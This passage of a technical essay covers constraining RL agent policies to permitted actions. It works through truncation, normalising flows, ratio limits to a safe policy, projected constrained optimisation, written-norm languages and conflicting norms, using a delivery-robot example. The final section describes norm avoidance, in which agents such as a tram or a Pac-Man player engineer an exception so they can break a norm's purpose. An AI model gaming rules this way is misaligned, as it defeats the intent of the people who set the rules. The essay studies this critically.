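D(p‖π) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x)/π(x) ) dx.

The proof for bans also applies here. The projected policy is a truncated normal distribution, which is the base density with everything below 1 removed and the rest divided by its area. The base policy assigns probability 0.159 to values of at least 1, so the divergence is −log 0.159, or 1.84 nats. The robot's average position moves from 0 to 1.53.

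Engineers often clip the value instead, replacing anything below 1 with 1. This is the continuous form of redirection, and it moves the robot less, to an average position of 1.08. But it puts 84% of the probability on a single point, which has zero probability under the base policy, so the KL divergence is infinite. Rounding the positions makes the divergence finite, but it is still large and grows as the rounding gets finer. It is about 6.9 nats if the robot records positions to the nearest millimetre, and 8.8 nats to the nearest tenth of a millimetre.

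In most learned policies for continuous actions, a neural network computes the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over actions for each situation. A normal distribution cannot comply with this norm, because it gives every interval of actions a positive probability.

If the norm instead required only that the average position be at least 1, exponential tilting would multiply the base density by exp(λx), giving a normal distribution with mean λ and the same standard deviation. Setting λ = 1 meets the requirement with a divergence of 0.5 nats, but the robot still drives less than 1 metre to the right half the time.

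| Policy | Average position | Chance of less than 1 metre | KL divergence from π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 1.53 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Clipped normal | 1.08 | 0 | infinite |
| Closest policy with an average of at least 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Closest normal with at most a 1% chance of less than 1 metre | 1.59 | 1% | 2.17 |

A designer can enforce the ban by sampling from the truncated policy or by mapping every output into the permitted region, but the actions then no longer follow a normal distribution. To keep the normal distribution, the designer can weaken the ban, as in the last row.

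### Sampling from a truncated policy

Sampling from a truncated policy is easy when the action is a single quantity. If F(x) is the base policy's probability of a value no greater than x, the program draws a number y uniformly between 0 and 1 and finds the x for which F(x) = F(1) + y(1 − F(1)). For y = 0.5, the robot drives 1.41 metres to the right.

If the base policy chooses several quantities independently and each has its own fixed range, the program can truncate each quantity's distribution separately. Truncation is harder if the limits interact, for example if the permitted speed depends on the distance from a pedestrian, because the probability π(S) of the permitted region is then an integral that usually has no closed form. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) approximates this integral with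 boxes. For a convex region, a large box inside it gives a lower bound on π(S), and the smallest box around it gives an upper bound. The estimate is a weighted average of the two bounds. With d quantities, the upper bound has weight 1/2^d, because the fraction of the outer box that a convex region fills can shrink rapidly as d grows. For regions with holes or gaps, the paper uses several non-overlapping boxes.

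Resampling works for continuous policies too, and it draws an action without computing π(S). The robot needs 6.3 attempts on average. But if ten independent quantities each had a limit like this one, redrawing all ten together would take about 99 million attempts.

Stolz and colleagues therefore stop after a fixed number of rejections and switch to a random walk. The walk starts at a permitted point, picks a random line through it, draws a new point from the part of the line inside the region, and repeats from there. For convex regions that aren't too elongated, the time the walk needs grows with the cube of the number of quantities, however small π(S) is. Unlike a fixed fallback action, the walk approximates the truncated policy.

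### Maps into the permitted region

A program can also transform the network's output so that the result is always permissible. For the robot, the map x → 1 + exp(x) turns any number into one above 1. If the map is smooth and invertible, the density of the result is the density of the original value divided by the rate at which the map stretches the line there. A chain of such maps is called a normalising flow.

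A map can send every action into the permissible set without producing the KL projection. If x comes from the robot's base policy π, the distribution of 1 + exp(x) has a mean of 2.65 and a divergence from π of 5.34 nats, nearly three times the minimum. The exact projection comes from sending x to the value at which F equals F(1) + F(x)(1 − F(1)), which is the sampling formula above with F(x) in place of y.

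In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024) build such maps by hand, one for each constraint. Their simulated agent moves around a plane towards a series of targets. It must avoid obstacles and keep its battery above 20%. The battery map squeezes the proposed movement into a circle, which shrinks and shifts towards the nearest charging station as the battery runs down. A second map then squeezes the result into a rectangle free of obstacles. An engineer can plot the policy after each map to see what each constraint changed.

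Over three training runs, this agent learned the task as quickly as an unconstrained agent and almost never violated a constraint, even early in training. An agent penalised 100 for each violation became too cautious to do the task well. An agent with learned Lagrange multipliers came close to the best performance only at the end of training, after many early violations. The comparison favours the maps because the designers supplied knowledge of the obstacles and charging stations that the other agents had to learn.

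The order of the maps matters because only the rule enforced by the last map is certain to hold. Rietz and colleagues use the order to set priorities, and put obstacle avoidance last. They also claim that the final policy stays within the overlap of all the permitted regions, but whether it does depends on the maps. Suppose one rule requires a speed between 3 and 4, and a second requires one between 0 and 10. If the second map is 10/(1 + exp(−x)), it turns speeds of 3 and 4 into about 9.5 and 9.8, which break the first rule even though any speed between 3 and 4 would satisfy both.

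Hand-built maps also require regions with simple shapes. Rietz and colleagues developed theirs for boxes, spheres and ellipsoids. They describe an alternative called FlowPG, which learns the map from a large set of permitted actions that a program must first collect. Theile and colleagues train a network to turn uniformly random inputs into uniformly random permitted actions. A second network learns which input to choose for a given task, so the first can be reused for many tasks under the same constraints.

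Gaps in the set of permissible actions are a problem for any continuous map. If the robot must stay at least 1 metre from the centre line, on either side, no continuous map from the whole real line can reach both sides without producing values in between. Theile and colleagues' network can cover separate regions approximately, but it still maps some inputs into the gap. Truncation avoids the gap, with a divergence of 1.15 nats.

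### Projecting within a family of policies

Parametric projection looks for the closest policy within a fixed family, such as the normal distributions. No normal distribution satisfies the ban, so the rule has to allow some violations. If the robot may be less than 1 metre to the right at most 1% of the time, the closest normal policy has mean 1.59 and standard deviation 0.25, and its divergence from π is 2.17 nats. The closest policy of any form under the same rule has a divergence of 1.77 nats, so restricting the policy to normal distributions adds 0.40 nats.

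The divergence rises as the tolerance falls. At a tolerance of one violation in a million, the closest normal policy is 2.86 nats from π, one nat more than the truncated policy, which never violates the rule. As the tolerance approaches zero, the normal policy's standard deviation shrinks towards zero and its divergence from π grows without limit.

The projection may also no longer be unique, because the family of normal distributions is not convex (a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal). If the robot may drive on either side of the centre line with the same 1% tolerance, the normal policy with mean 1.59 and its mirror image with mean −1.59 are equally close to π. A designer can sometimes avoid this by choosing a constraint that makes the problem convex in the mean and standard deviation.

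### Limiting the ratio to a safe policy

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use a constraint of this kind. They start with a policy r that is known to be fairly safe, and a second policy π that performs better but may be dangerous. The method replaces π with the closest policy that never makes any action more than α times as likely as r does. (Cloete and colleagues call r the base policy. Here the base policy is π, the one the program projects.)

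#### The guarantee

The program first measures how safe r is by running it for N episodes and counting the failures. If there are none, the true probability of failure is, with confidence 1 − β, at most the ε for which (1 − ε)^N = β. For 10,000 episodes and β = 10⁻⁷, this bound is 0.16%. A similar formula gives the bound when there are some failures. In the experiments, Cloete and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.9%.

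The second step limits the new policy p to p(a) ≤ αr(a) for every action in every situation. The probability of a complete run is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, and each of the policy's T factors is at most α times as large under p as under r. Every unsafe run is therefore at most α^T times as likely, so

probability of failure under p ≤ εα^T.

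This argument requires no model of the environment. It also covers other requirements on a whole run, such as reaching a goal in time.

The ratio limit is stricter than the KL ball around an approved policy. If p(a)/r(a) never exceeds α, the average of its logarithm under p, which is D(p‖r), is at most log α. But a policy with D(p‖r) below log α can still exceed the ratio α on some actions. With α = e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, an action that r takes once in a million decisions can rise to at most 1.105 in a million, whereas the earlier KL ball of 0.1 nats lets it rise to 1.2%.

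With a finite list of actions, the exact projection is simple. The program scales up the probabilities under π by a common factor, caps each one at αr(a), and chooses the factor so that the total is one. If r gives each of the robot's four routes probability 0.25 and α = 1.4, the cap is 0.35. The park and the cycle path each receive 0.35. The pavement and the road share the remaining 0.3 in proportion to their probabilities under π, receiving 0.225 and 0.075.

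#### The convex programme

For normal policies, the same procedure would produce a density with pieces of two different bell curves, so Cloete and colleagues search only among normal distributions. They assume that the policy chooses each quantity independently. For one quantity, let r have mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and let the new policy have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The largest ratio between the two densities is

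(σ_r/σ) exp( (μ − μ_r)² / (2(σ_r² − σ²)) ),

provided σ is less than σ_r. If σ were larger, the new policy would have heavier tails than r, and the ratio would grow without limit for extreme actions. With several quantities, the program multiplies their ratios together and requires the product to be at most α.

Taking logarithms makes this constraint convex in the means and standard deviations, and the KL divergence from π is also convex in them. A standard solver therefore finds the unique closest normal policy in a few milliseconds before every action.

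The limit on the mean is tight. With one quantity, the mean can move by at most 0.21 standard deviations of the safe policy when α = 1.25, 1.2 when α = 5, and 2.5 when α = 100. A safe policy that varies its actions widely therefore leaves more room for improvement, which is why Cloete and colleagues trained theirs to stay exploratory.

#### The experiments

The test used a simulated vehicle that chose its forward force and turning speed and had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of decisions, so Cloete and colleagues let the vehicle choose a new action only a tenth as often as usual and cut the limit on an episode to 21 decisions. Under the safe policy, successful episodes took 14.0 decisions on average.

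They compared two ways of obtaining the faster policy. In one, they trained it to reach the goal quickly, ignoring the hazard, and projected it only when testing. In the other, they used Projected PPO, an algorithm that runs the projected policy during training and learns from the results. It also stops the unprojected policy from drifting far from the projected one. They tested each version on 1,000 episodes for every value of α.

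At α = 1.12, the guaranteed limit on failures was about 10%, and both versions reached the goal in 13.7 decisions, a gain of 2.1%. At α = 1.25, the limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing. But the upper bound calculated from the test episodes stayed near 2.5% over this whole range. That bound partly reflects the number of tests, because 1,000 episodes without a failure would still give a bound of 1.6% at the confidence level used for r.

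The larger gains came at α = 100, far beyond the range of the guarantee. The version trained with projection needed 12.0 decisions, and its measured bound was still 2.5%. The version projected only during testing needed 11.3, but it failed much more often, and its average path crossed the hazard.

The guarantee is therefore too pessimistic for most uses. To keep the failure limit from doubling over 21 decisions, α can't exceed 1.034, and the mean can move only about 3% of a standard deviation at each decision. For 1,000 decisions, the largest α is 1.0007. The bound is loose because it assumes that every action on every unsafe run became more likely by the full factor α. Probabilities must sum to one, so when some actions become more likely, others must become less likely.

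### Projecting onto a cost limit during training

An earlier method, from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), projects the policy during training. It trains agents to maximise total reward while keeping the expected total cost of a run below a limit. Both totals are discounted, so later rewards and costs count for less. Each update first improves the reward, ignoring the cost, while changing the policy by at most a small KL divergence δ. It then projects the resulting policy back onto the set of policies that meet the cost limit.

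The immediate predecessor, Constrained Policy Optimization (2017), looked for an update that satisfied both the KL limit and the cost limit. If the current policy was far over the cost limit, no such update existed, and the method had to use whole updates just to reduce the cost. Separating the steps avoids this because the projection may move the policy further than δ.

#### The approximate projection

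An exact projection is impractical for a neural network with many weights, so Yang and colleagues approximate it. For a small change d in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½dᵀHd. The Fisher information matrix H measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to the weights. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence doesn't change this approximation, so the I-projection and the reverse projection coincide. They also replace the cost with a linear estimate.

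Let θ_k be the current weights, θ′ the weights after the reward step, v the gradient of the cost, and b the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. The projection minimises ½(θ − θ′)ᵀH(θ − θ′) subject to vᵀ(θ − θ_k) + b ≤ 0. The solution is

θ = θ′ − κH⁻¹v, where κ = max( 0, (vᵀ(θ′ − θ_k) + b) / (vᵀH⁻¹v) ).

For the delivery robot, this update is exponential tilting. If the policy has a separate softmax score for each route and the constraint limits average cost, H⁻¹v is the list of route costs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. The update lowers each score by κ times the route's cost, so κ plays the role of λ. κ equals the excess cost divided by the variance of the cost, which is the first Newton step for finding λ.

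One update isn't always enough. With a limit of τ = 1 and no reward step, κ is 1.75/1.79, or 0.98, while the exact λ is 1.11. The resulting average cost is 1.14, which still exceeds the limit. A second update lowers it to 1.01.

#### Why the policy can still exceed the limit

As in this example, the straight-line estimate of the cost is accurate only near the current weights. With a learned policy, errors also arise because the program estimates the costs and H from a limited number of runs, and because it assumes that the new policy will lead to the same situations as the old one. A robot that changes its route, for example, will encounter different pedestrians.

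If the current policy meets the limit, Yang and colleagues prove that the new cost exceeds it by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action could raise the future cost in the worst situation. With their step size of δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 140ε, which is seldom reassuring. The proof also treats KL divergence as symmetric, which is only approximately true for small steps. If the current policy is already over the limit, the bound is larger still.

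#### Results and later methods

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated movement tasks, each with a simple and a four-legged robot, and on two traffic tasks, with five training runs each. They report that it averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. In the two movement tasks with the simple robot, it accumulated 66 and 15 times less violation than Constrained Policy Optimization for the same gain in reward. It was the only method to learn policies that met or nearly met the limits in every task, with slight violations remaining in the traffic tasks.

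Yang and colleagues also tried the projection with squared distance between weights in place of KL divergence. This version satisfied the constraints better, while the KL version improved the reward more steadily. They attribute the difference to errors in estimating the matrix H, which can send the cost correction in a bad direction. KL divergence can therefore lose its theoretical advantage when H is approximated.

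Later methods changed different parts of this design. According to Cloete and colleagues, Milosevic and colleagues (2024) excluded unsafe policies from the region of allowed updates, which makes a separate correction unnecessary. SPoRt limits the probability of failure instead of the expected cost, and solves its projection at every decision rather than once per weight update.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) projects the network's outputs instead of its weights. The method calculates the nearest safe action in each recorded situation, holds these targets fixed, and trains the network towards them for several steps. One weight update generally can't produce all the projected actions, because changing a weight affects the actions in many situations. The analysis guarantees progress only if the fitting errors are small enough, and it uses Euclidean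 distance between actions rather than KL divergence between policies.

### Whether to project in training

A designer can train a policy without the rule and project it only after training. This leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and lets the designer project the same policy again when the rules change. But the agent may break the rule during training, and the network never learns what works best after projection. The vehicle experiment suggests that the second problem can be serious. At α = 100, the policy trained with projection was far safer than the one trained without it, although the two versions also used different learning algorithms.

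Projecting during training prevents those violations but can hide information from the learner. If a program replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, many different proposed actions lead to the same executed action and the same reward, so the learner can't tell which of them was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing.

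Suppose the robot clips its position to at least 1 metre, and its reward is the distance it keeps after clipping. Raising the mean of the normal policy improves the average reward only through proposals that are already above 1. The gradient therefore equals the probability of such a proposal, which is 0.16 when the mean is 0 but 0.00003 when the mean is −3, so learning almost stops there.

When an action has several quantities, the nearest-point projection removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary and keeps the part along it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the whole gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, the optimisation can stay stuck indefinitely.

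#### Where the projection sits

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the projection in training. The designer can treat it as part of the environment, so that the network proposes any action and a separate critic network learns to predict the resulting reward. Or the designer can treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate gradients through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same with both methods, so the choice affects only how well the agent learns.

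Aliasing did more damage in their experiments when the projection was part of the policy, because the calculated gradient is then exactly zero in some directions. When the projection is part of the environment, the critic only approximates the flat reward, so it may still supply some gradient. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed action and the executed one. For the robot with a mean of −3, a penalty of 1 point per metre would raise the gradient from almost zero to about 1. With suitable penalties, projection inside the policy matched or outperformed projection in the environment on a range of tasks. However, the penalty also changes the objective. If the best position were exactly 1 metre, the robot would learn to aim further right to avoid penalties for random proposals below 1.

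Truncation avoids aliasing because every permitted action keeps its own density. But the learning rule uses the derivative of the logarithm of the policy's density, so it must include π(S), which depends on the network's weights. For the robot, the derivative with respect to the mean is x − 1.53 for the truncated policy and x for the original one. Over the truncated policy's actions, the first averages zero, as it should, but the second averages 1.53, so a learner that used it would raise the mean even if every position earned the same reward. Subtracting the exact average reward would cancel this error, but learners have only estimates of that average.

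*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) introduced truncation as one of three ways to mask continuous actions, and used the original density in the learning rule. Stolz and colleagues found that this approximation severely degrades performance. Their more accurate estimates of π(S) significantly improved performance on three benchmark tasks.

#### Exploration

The projection also determines which actions the agent tries during training. With clipping, 84% of the robot's attempts are at exactly 1 metre and only 2.3% are at more than 2 metres. Truncation spreads the attempts over the permitted region, with 14% at more than 2 metres, so the robot learns more about the other permitted distances.

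Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Policy Transport over Multi-Layer Network Feasibility Geometry*, analyse a projection for communication networks with many interacting limits. They prove that when a constraint is active, projection leaves random variation in the proposals only along the boundary. Their method also shifts each proposal towards higher predicted reward before projecting it. To a first approximation, this never lowers the predicted reward compared with projection alone. In two simulated wireless systems, the method achieved 37.5% and 41.5% more useful output than the best competitor. The shift helps only if the learned reward prediction is accurate near the boundary.

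If the city later reduced the robot's minimum distance from 1 metre to half a metre, neither the clipped nor the truncated robot would have any experience of the newly permitted positions.

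## Applying written norms

The projections so far started from a known set S of permissible actions. But a city council writes its rules in sentences, and a program has to turn them into the set of permissible actions for each situation. Gelfond and Lobo designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) for this purpose in 2008. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extended AOPL with penalties for breaking a rule.

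### From sentences to permissible actions

An AOPL rule can permit an action, prohibit it, or oblige the agent to take it or to refrain from it, and each rule can have conditions. Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeasible rules, marked by the word "normally", give way to any strict rule that contradicts them and to any contradicting defeasible rule that the author has ranked above them. (Gelfond and Lobo call a collection of such rules a policy. Here it is a rule set, because a policy is a list of probabilities.)

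Suppose the city adopts four rules for delivery robots:

1. Normally, robots may not use the park.
2. Normally, a robot carrying medicines may use the park. This rule ranks above rule 1.
3. Robots may not use the cycle path during rush hour.
4. Robots must use the road when the paths are icy.

For each delivery, the program finds the rules whose conditions hold and discards any that another rule overrides. Each remaining prohibition removes one route from S, and each remaining obligation removes every route except the one it requires. Permissions matter only when they override a prohibition, as rule 2 does.

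| Situation | Permissible routes | Park | Cycle path | Pavement | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parcel, midday | Cycle path, pavement, road | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary parcel, rush hour | Pavement, road | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Medicines, midday | All four | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Medicines, rush hour | Park, pavement, road | 0.71 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Icy paths | Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

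The description of the situation now has to include the robot's cargo, the time of day and the state of the paths. If the robot can do several things at once, such as driving and ringing a bell, each combination counts as one action. An obligation to ring the bell then removes every combination that doesn't include ringing it.

The table assumes that the robot may use any route the rules don't mention. AOPL leaves this open, because it has a separate category for actions that are neither explicitly permitted nor explicitly prohibited. If the city prohibited every route the rules don't mention, a robot carrying medicines at midday would have to use the park, and one carrying an ordinary parcel would have no permissible route, because only rule 2 permits anything. The safe mode of an earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan prefers explicitly permitted actions but still allows those the rules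 don't mention.

Without the ranking of rule 2 above rule 1, the two rules contradict each other whenever the robot carries medicines, and AOPL's logic gives two equally valid answers, one with the park and one without. Tummala and Inclezan treat such ambiguity as a flaw and assume that the rule set's author has removed it. A rule set can also oblige an agent to do something the same set prohibits, because AOPL doesn't automatically link obligations to permissions.

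### Bans, costs and rules that need a memory

A ban suits a norm if the current situation and the chosen action are enough to tell whether the agent breaks the norm, and if no violation is acceptable. "Stop when pedestrians are crossing" is one example.

Numerical penalties suit norms that an agent can break to different degrees and norms that limit how often it does something. For instance, Tummala and Inclezan's rules for a simulated car give 1 penalty point for driving slightly too fast in a low-speed zone and 3 points for exceeding the limit by 20 mph or more.

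Other norms fit neither form until the situation includes some history. In one of Tummala and Inclezan's test environments, an agent moves through a building with locked doors and may use its badge at most three times. The fourth use looks like the first unless the situation includes a count. Adding a counter from 0 to 3 turns the rule into an ordinary ban on using the badge when the counter is at 3, but it also multiplies the number of situations by up to four.

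Rules with deadlines also require the situation to include past actions. Suppose the robot must pass an inspection point on the road at least once in every three deliveries. A single delivery by another route does not break this rule by itself, so the situation has to include the number of deliveries left and whether the robot has already passed the inspection point. Stepwise projection leaves the first two deliveries unchanged and forces the robot onto the road for the third in 90% of cases, with an average divergence of 2.70 nats. Whole-sequence projection changes the policy from the first delivery, when the robot takes the road 35% of the time, and its divergence is 1.95 nats.

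Some duties arise only from a violation. Suppose a robot that has entered the closed park must report to the warden before its next delivery. A policy that obeys the ban never triggers this duty, but a navigation error may still take the robot into the park. The program must then record the unreported entry and clear the record when the robot reports. It must also solve a new projection problem that starts from the violation. The whole-sequence formula cannot be used here, because the probability of finishing without a violation is already zero. If a limit on average cost replaced the ban, the duty would arise regularly. With a limit of 1.5, for example, the robot would have to report after 13% of its deliveries.

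### Penalties for breaking a norm

Tummala and Inclezan want agents to be able to break minor rules when the stakes are high, as in a rescue. They attach penalty points to each prohibition and obligation, and the agent incurs them at every step for each rule it breaks. A planner searches for the best complete plan. In normal conditions it minimises points first and travel time second, but in an emergency it minimises travel time first.

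On one trip through the simulated town, the normal plan, which included a stop for a school bus, took 67 units of time and incurred no points. The emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 points, because the car entered a closed street and broke the speed limit on all four stretches of its route.

In an emergency, saving time takes priority over any number of penalty points, so even a 50-point penalty wouldn't protect pedestrians. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a constraint that rejects any plan that breaks a rule protecting people. In one test, the emergency car drove at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone but stopped for people crossing the street. Harders and Inclezan's planner, which in its risky mode ignored the rules and minimised the number of actions, didn't stop. If every available plan would harm someone, the constraint rejects them all. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan suggest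 replacing it with an instruction to minimise harmful violations before anything else.

The planner took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds for each of ten traffic scenarios with six possible speeds. Three scenarios with eleven speeds and more obstacles took 12.6 to 18.6 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. The penalties were illustrative, and Tummala and Inclezan expect specialists in traffic regulation and ethics to set the real ones.

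Their planner chooses a single plan and has no base policy, but KL projection can use the same points as penalties. With λ = 0.69, each point halves an action's probability relative to the others, so a grave violation, at 3 points, cuts it to an eighth, the same as three minor violations. If the city considers a grave violation a hundred times worse than a minor one, the points have to reflect that. Minimising the points outright amounts to banning every action except those with the fewest points.

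### Conflicting norms

Norms conflict when each allows some actions but no action satisfies them all. The compliant set C is then empty, so the policy cannot be projected onto it. Suppose the fire service needs the road kept clear, and the penalty for breaking this norm is 3 points. A school norm and a street festival norm, each with a penalty of 2 points, both prohibit the park, the cycle path and the pavement, so every route breaks at least one norm.

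| Method | Permissible routes | Park | Cycle path | Pavement | Road | KL divergence from π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order, with the fire service first | Park, cycle path, pavement | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Least total penalty | Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Referral to a person | None until the person decides | – | – | – | – | – |

A priority order enforces the most important norm first and applies each lower norm only if some of the remaining actions satisfy it. The city has to rank its norms but doesn't have to assign them numbers. The drawback is that a norm at the top outweighs any number of norms below it. In this example, the robot stays off the road even though each of the other routes breaks two norms. AOPL only supports rankings between defeasible rules, so it can't resolve a conflict between two strict rules.

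The maps of Rietz and colleagues can handle such conflicts, because the last map moves the policy into the region of the highest-priority constraint even when the permitted regions don't overlap. Successive renormalisations can't, because the first gives every action outside its own set probability zero and the second then has to divide by zero. A designer who uses KL projection therefore has to resolve the conflict before projecting.

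Minimising the total penalty takes all the norms into account, but the result depends on how the city has written them. The road carries a penalty of 3 points and each other route carries 4, so the robot must take the road. If the city merged the school and festival norms into one norm worth 2 points, the other routes would carry a smaller penalty than the road, and the robot would have to avoid the road. Anyone writing a points system therefore needs to check whether two overlapping norms penalise the same wrong twice.

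Referral to a person suits conflicts that nobody anticipated, provided the robot can safely wait and the person answers in time. That person still has to decide which norm to set aside. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an automated alternative called Jiminy, which resolves such conflicts by weighing arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Someone has to supply those arguments in advance.

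The robot shouldn't use KL divergence to choose which norms to break. Breaking the two lesser norms has a divergence of 0.05 nats, compared with 3.0 for breaking the fire service's norm, but only because the robot seldom uses the road. If it normally used the road for 95% of its deliveries, blocking the fire engines would have the lower divergence.

Before a program can compute a projection, people have to decide what the situation includes, how to treat actions the norms don't mention, which rules have exceptions, which norms are absolute, and which norm gives way when norms conflict. They also need a fallback for situations in which π never takes a permissible action. The formula then determines the projection without further judgement.

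### Choosing among software tools

The permissible set can also come from practical limits on what will work. Jiang and colleagues built NaviAgent, a system in which a language model can draw on thousands of software tools to answer requests. At each step, the model answers directly, asks the user for clarification, looks for a suitable chain of tools or runs one. A graph records which tools can supply inputs to which others. When a tool fails, the system substitutes an equivalent tool or finds another path through the graph. The state of the graph therefore determines which actions are permissible at any moment.

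Jiang and colleagues' theorem assumes that, in every context that occurs, the base policy gives the admissible actions a positive total probability. Renormalising the base policy over these actions in each context then gives the projected policy, which is unique only in contexts that occur because the average divergence ignores all others. A rule such as "after action p, always take action q" is a special case in which the admissible set has one member. The theorem covers a single step and takes the admissible sets as given. They explicitly don't claim that it describes how the whole system behaves as the graph changes.

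The experiments don't test the projection. On ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 5,000 tools, NaviAgent completed 55.2% of tasks successfully with the language model DeepSeek-V3, while the best competing system completed 44.9%. On 303 requests that used 50 live services, the figures were 64.6% and 52.6%. When Jiang and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, the two-level design alone achieved 42.4% on ToolBench, the graph raised this to 50.3%, and a better search method raised it to 55.2%. None of these experiments compares renormalisation with another way of reassigning the probability of inadmissible actions, and none measures the divergence from a base policy.

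In the closest experiment, a tenth of the services failed and later recovered. Removing failing tools and periodically retrying them raised the success rate from 44% to 48%, a difference of two requests out of 50. The experiment tested which tools to exclude, not how the agent should choose among the rest.

### Redirecting joint decisions in reinsurance

Reinsurance is insurance for insurance companies, and its contracts, called treaties, must satisfy solvency rules and internal risk limits. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, a preprint by a single author at the company Reinsurance Analytics, models treaty pricing as a Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP). Several language-model agents, each with a role such as pricing or capital, exchange proposals and objections until they agree on a joint decision that satisfies the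 norms.

The model redirects forbidden joint actions rather than using KL divergence. If the agents' joint policy gives probability to a forbidden action, the model moves that probability to the closest feasible one. The preprint doesn't define "closest". For example, lowering the amount of cover and raising the price might both make a treaty feasible, and an engineer would need a measure of distance to choose between them. Moving to the closest feasible action may also change several agents' decisions at once, so the agents need a way to coordinate.

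According to Lemma 1 of the preprint, there is always a compliant joint policy that gives forbidden actions zero probability and leaves the probability of every feasible action unchanged. This can't be true if the original policy ever takes a forbidden action. With the park closed, the three open routes would keep their probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the park would have zero. These add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the result isn't a policy. The proof sketch moves the park's probability to the closest feasible action, but this raises that action's probability, which the lemma says is unchanged.

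A corrected lemma would state only that no feasible action loses probability. The original lemma's intuition also holds for individual decisions, because feasible choices stay the same and only forbidden ones change. As shown in the discussion of total variation, many other rules, including renormalisation, have the same property.

The preprint tests four configurations on 500 synthetic treaties and averages the results over three random seeds. The configurations are a fixed set of pricing formulas, a single language model with access to the same simulators, the full group of agents, and the full group without the agents responsible for governance and human oversight.

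| Configuration | Pricing variance | Capital efficiency | Interpretation error | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Single language model | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Full group of agents | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Group without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The full group did best on all four measures. The group without governance misread treaty clauses slightly more often than the single model did, so the full group's lower error rate seems to come from checking and not from dividing the work. The intervention rate for the group without governance is hard to interpret because that group also lacks the agent that decides when to call a person.

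These results provide no evidence for or against redirection, because no configuration handles forbidden actions in another way. The results table also doesn't show how often each system broke a norm, although the discussion mentions a drop in proposals that violate solvency rules. All the treaties were synthetic, and all the agents used the same underlying language model with fixed instructions.

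### Objections to closeness as a standard

Critics can object to KL projection because the base policy may be a bad one to stay close to, or because the rules may not capture what their writers wanted.

#### Bad aims in the base policy

Renormalisation keeps the odds between permissible actions, even when those odds come from an aim nobody should have. Suppose the robot carries advertisements, and its operator trained it to be seen by as many pedestrians as possible. If training started with equal shares for the four routes and used the pedestrian cost as the reward, with β = 1, the base policy sends 83% of deliveries through the park.

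When the park closes, the projected policy sends 67% of deliveries along the cycle path, 24% along the pavement and 9% along the road. Its average burden on pedestrians is 1.58, compared with 1 for a robot that splits deliveries equally among the open routes. An earlier section showed that projecting a policy trained with a KL penalty gives the best compliant policy for the same reward and penalty. That helped when the reward was parcels delivered on time, but here it means the robot keeps seeking out pedestrians as effectively as the ban and the penalty allow.

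The defence is that the city banned the robot from the park, and the robot now stays out of it. If the city is worried about nuisance in general, it can add a cost limit. If it distrusts the operator's training, it can require a policy close to one the city has tested. Redirection and the other ways of reassigning probability would not remove the problem either, because they also leave the robot's remaining choices as they were. But the objection does show that a small divergence is evidence of good behaviour only if the base policy behaved well.

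#### Norm avoidance

Alcaraz studies agents that obey the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose. In norm avoidance, an agent brings about an exception to a norm so that it can do what the norm would otherwise prohibit. One example is an automated tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to collect extra passengers, becomes late, and then speeds. Another example is a version of Pac-Man in which the player may not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so an agent that maximises its score has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

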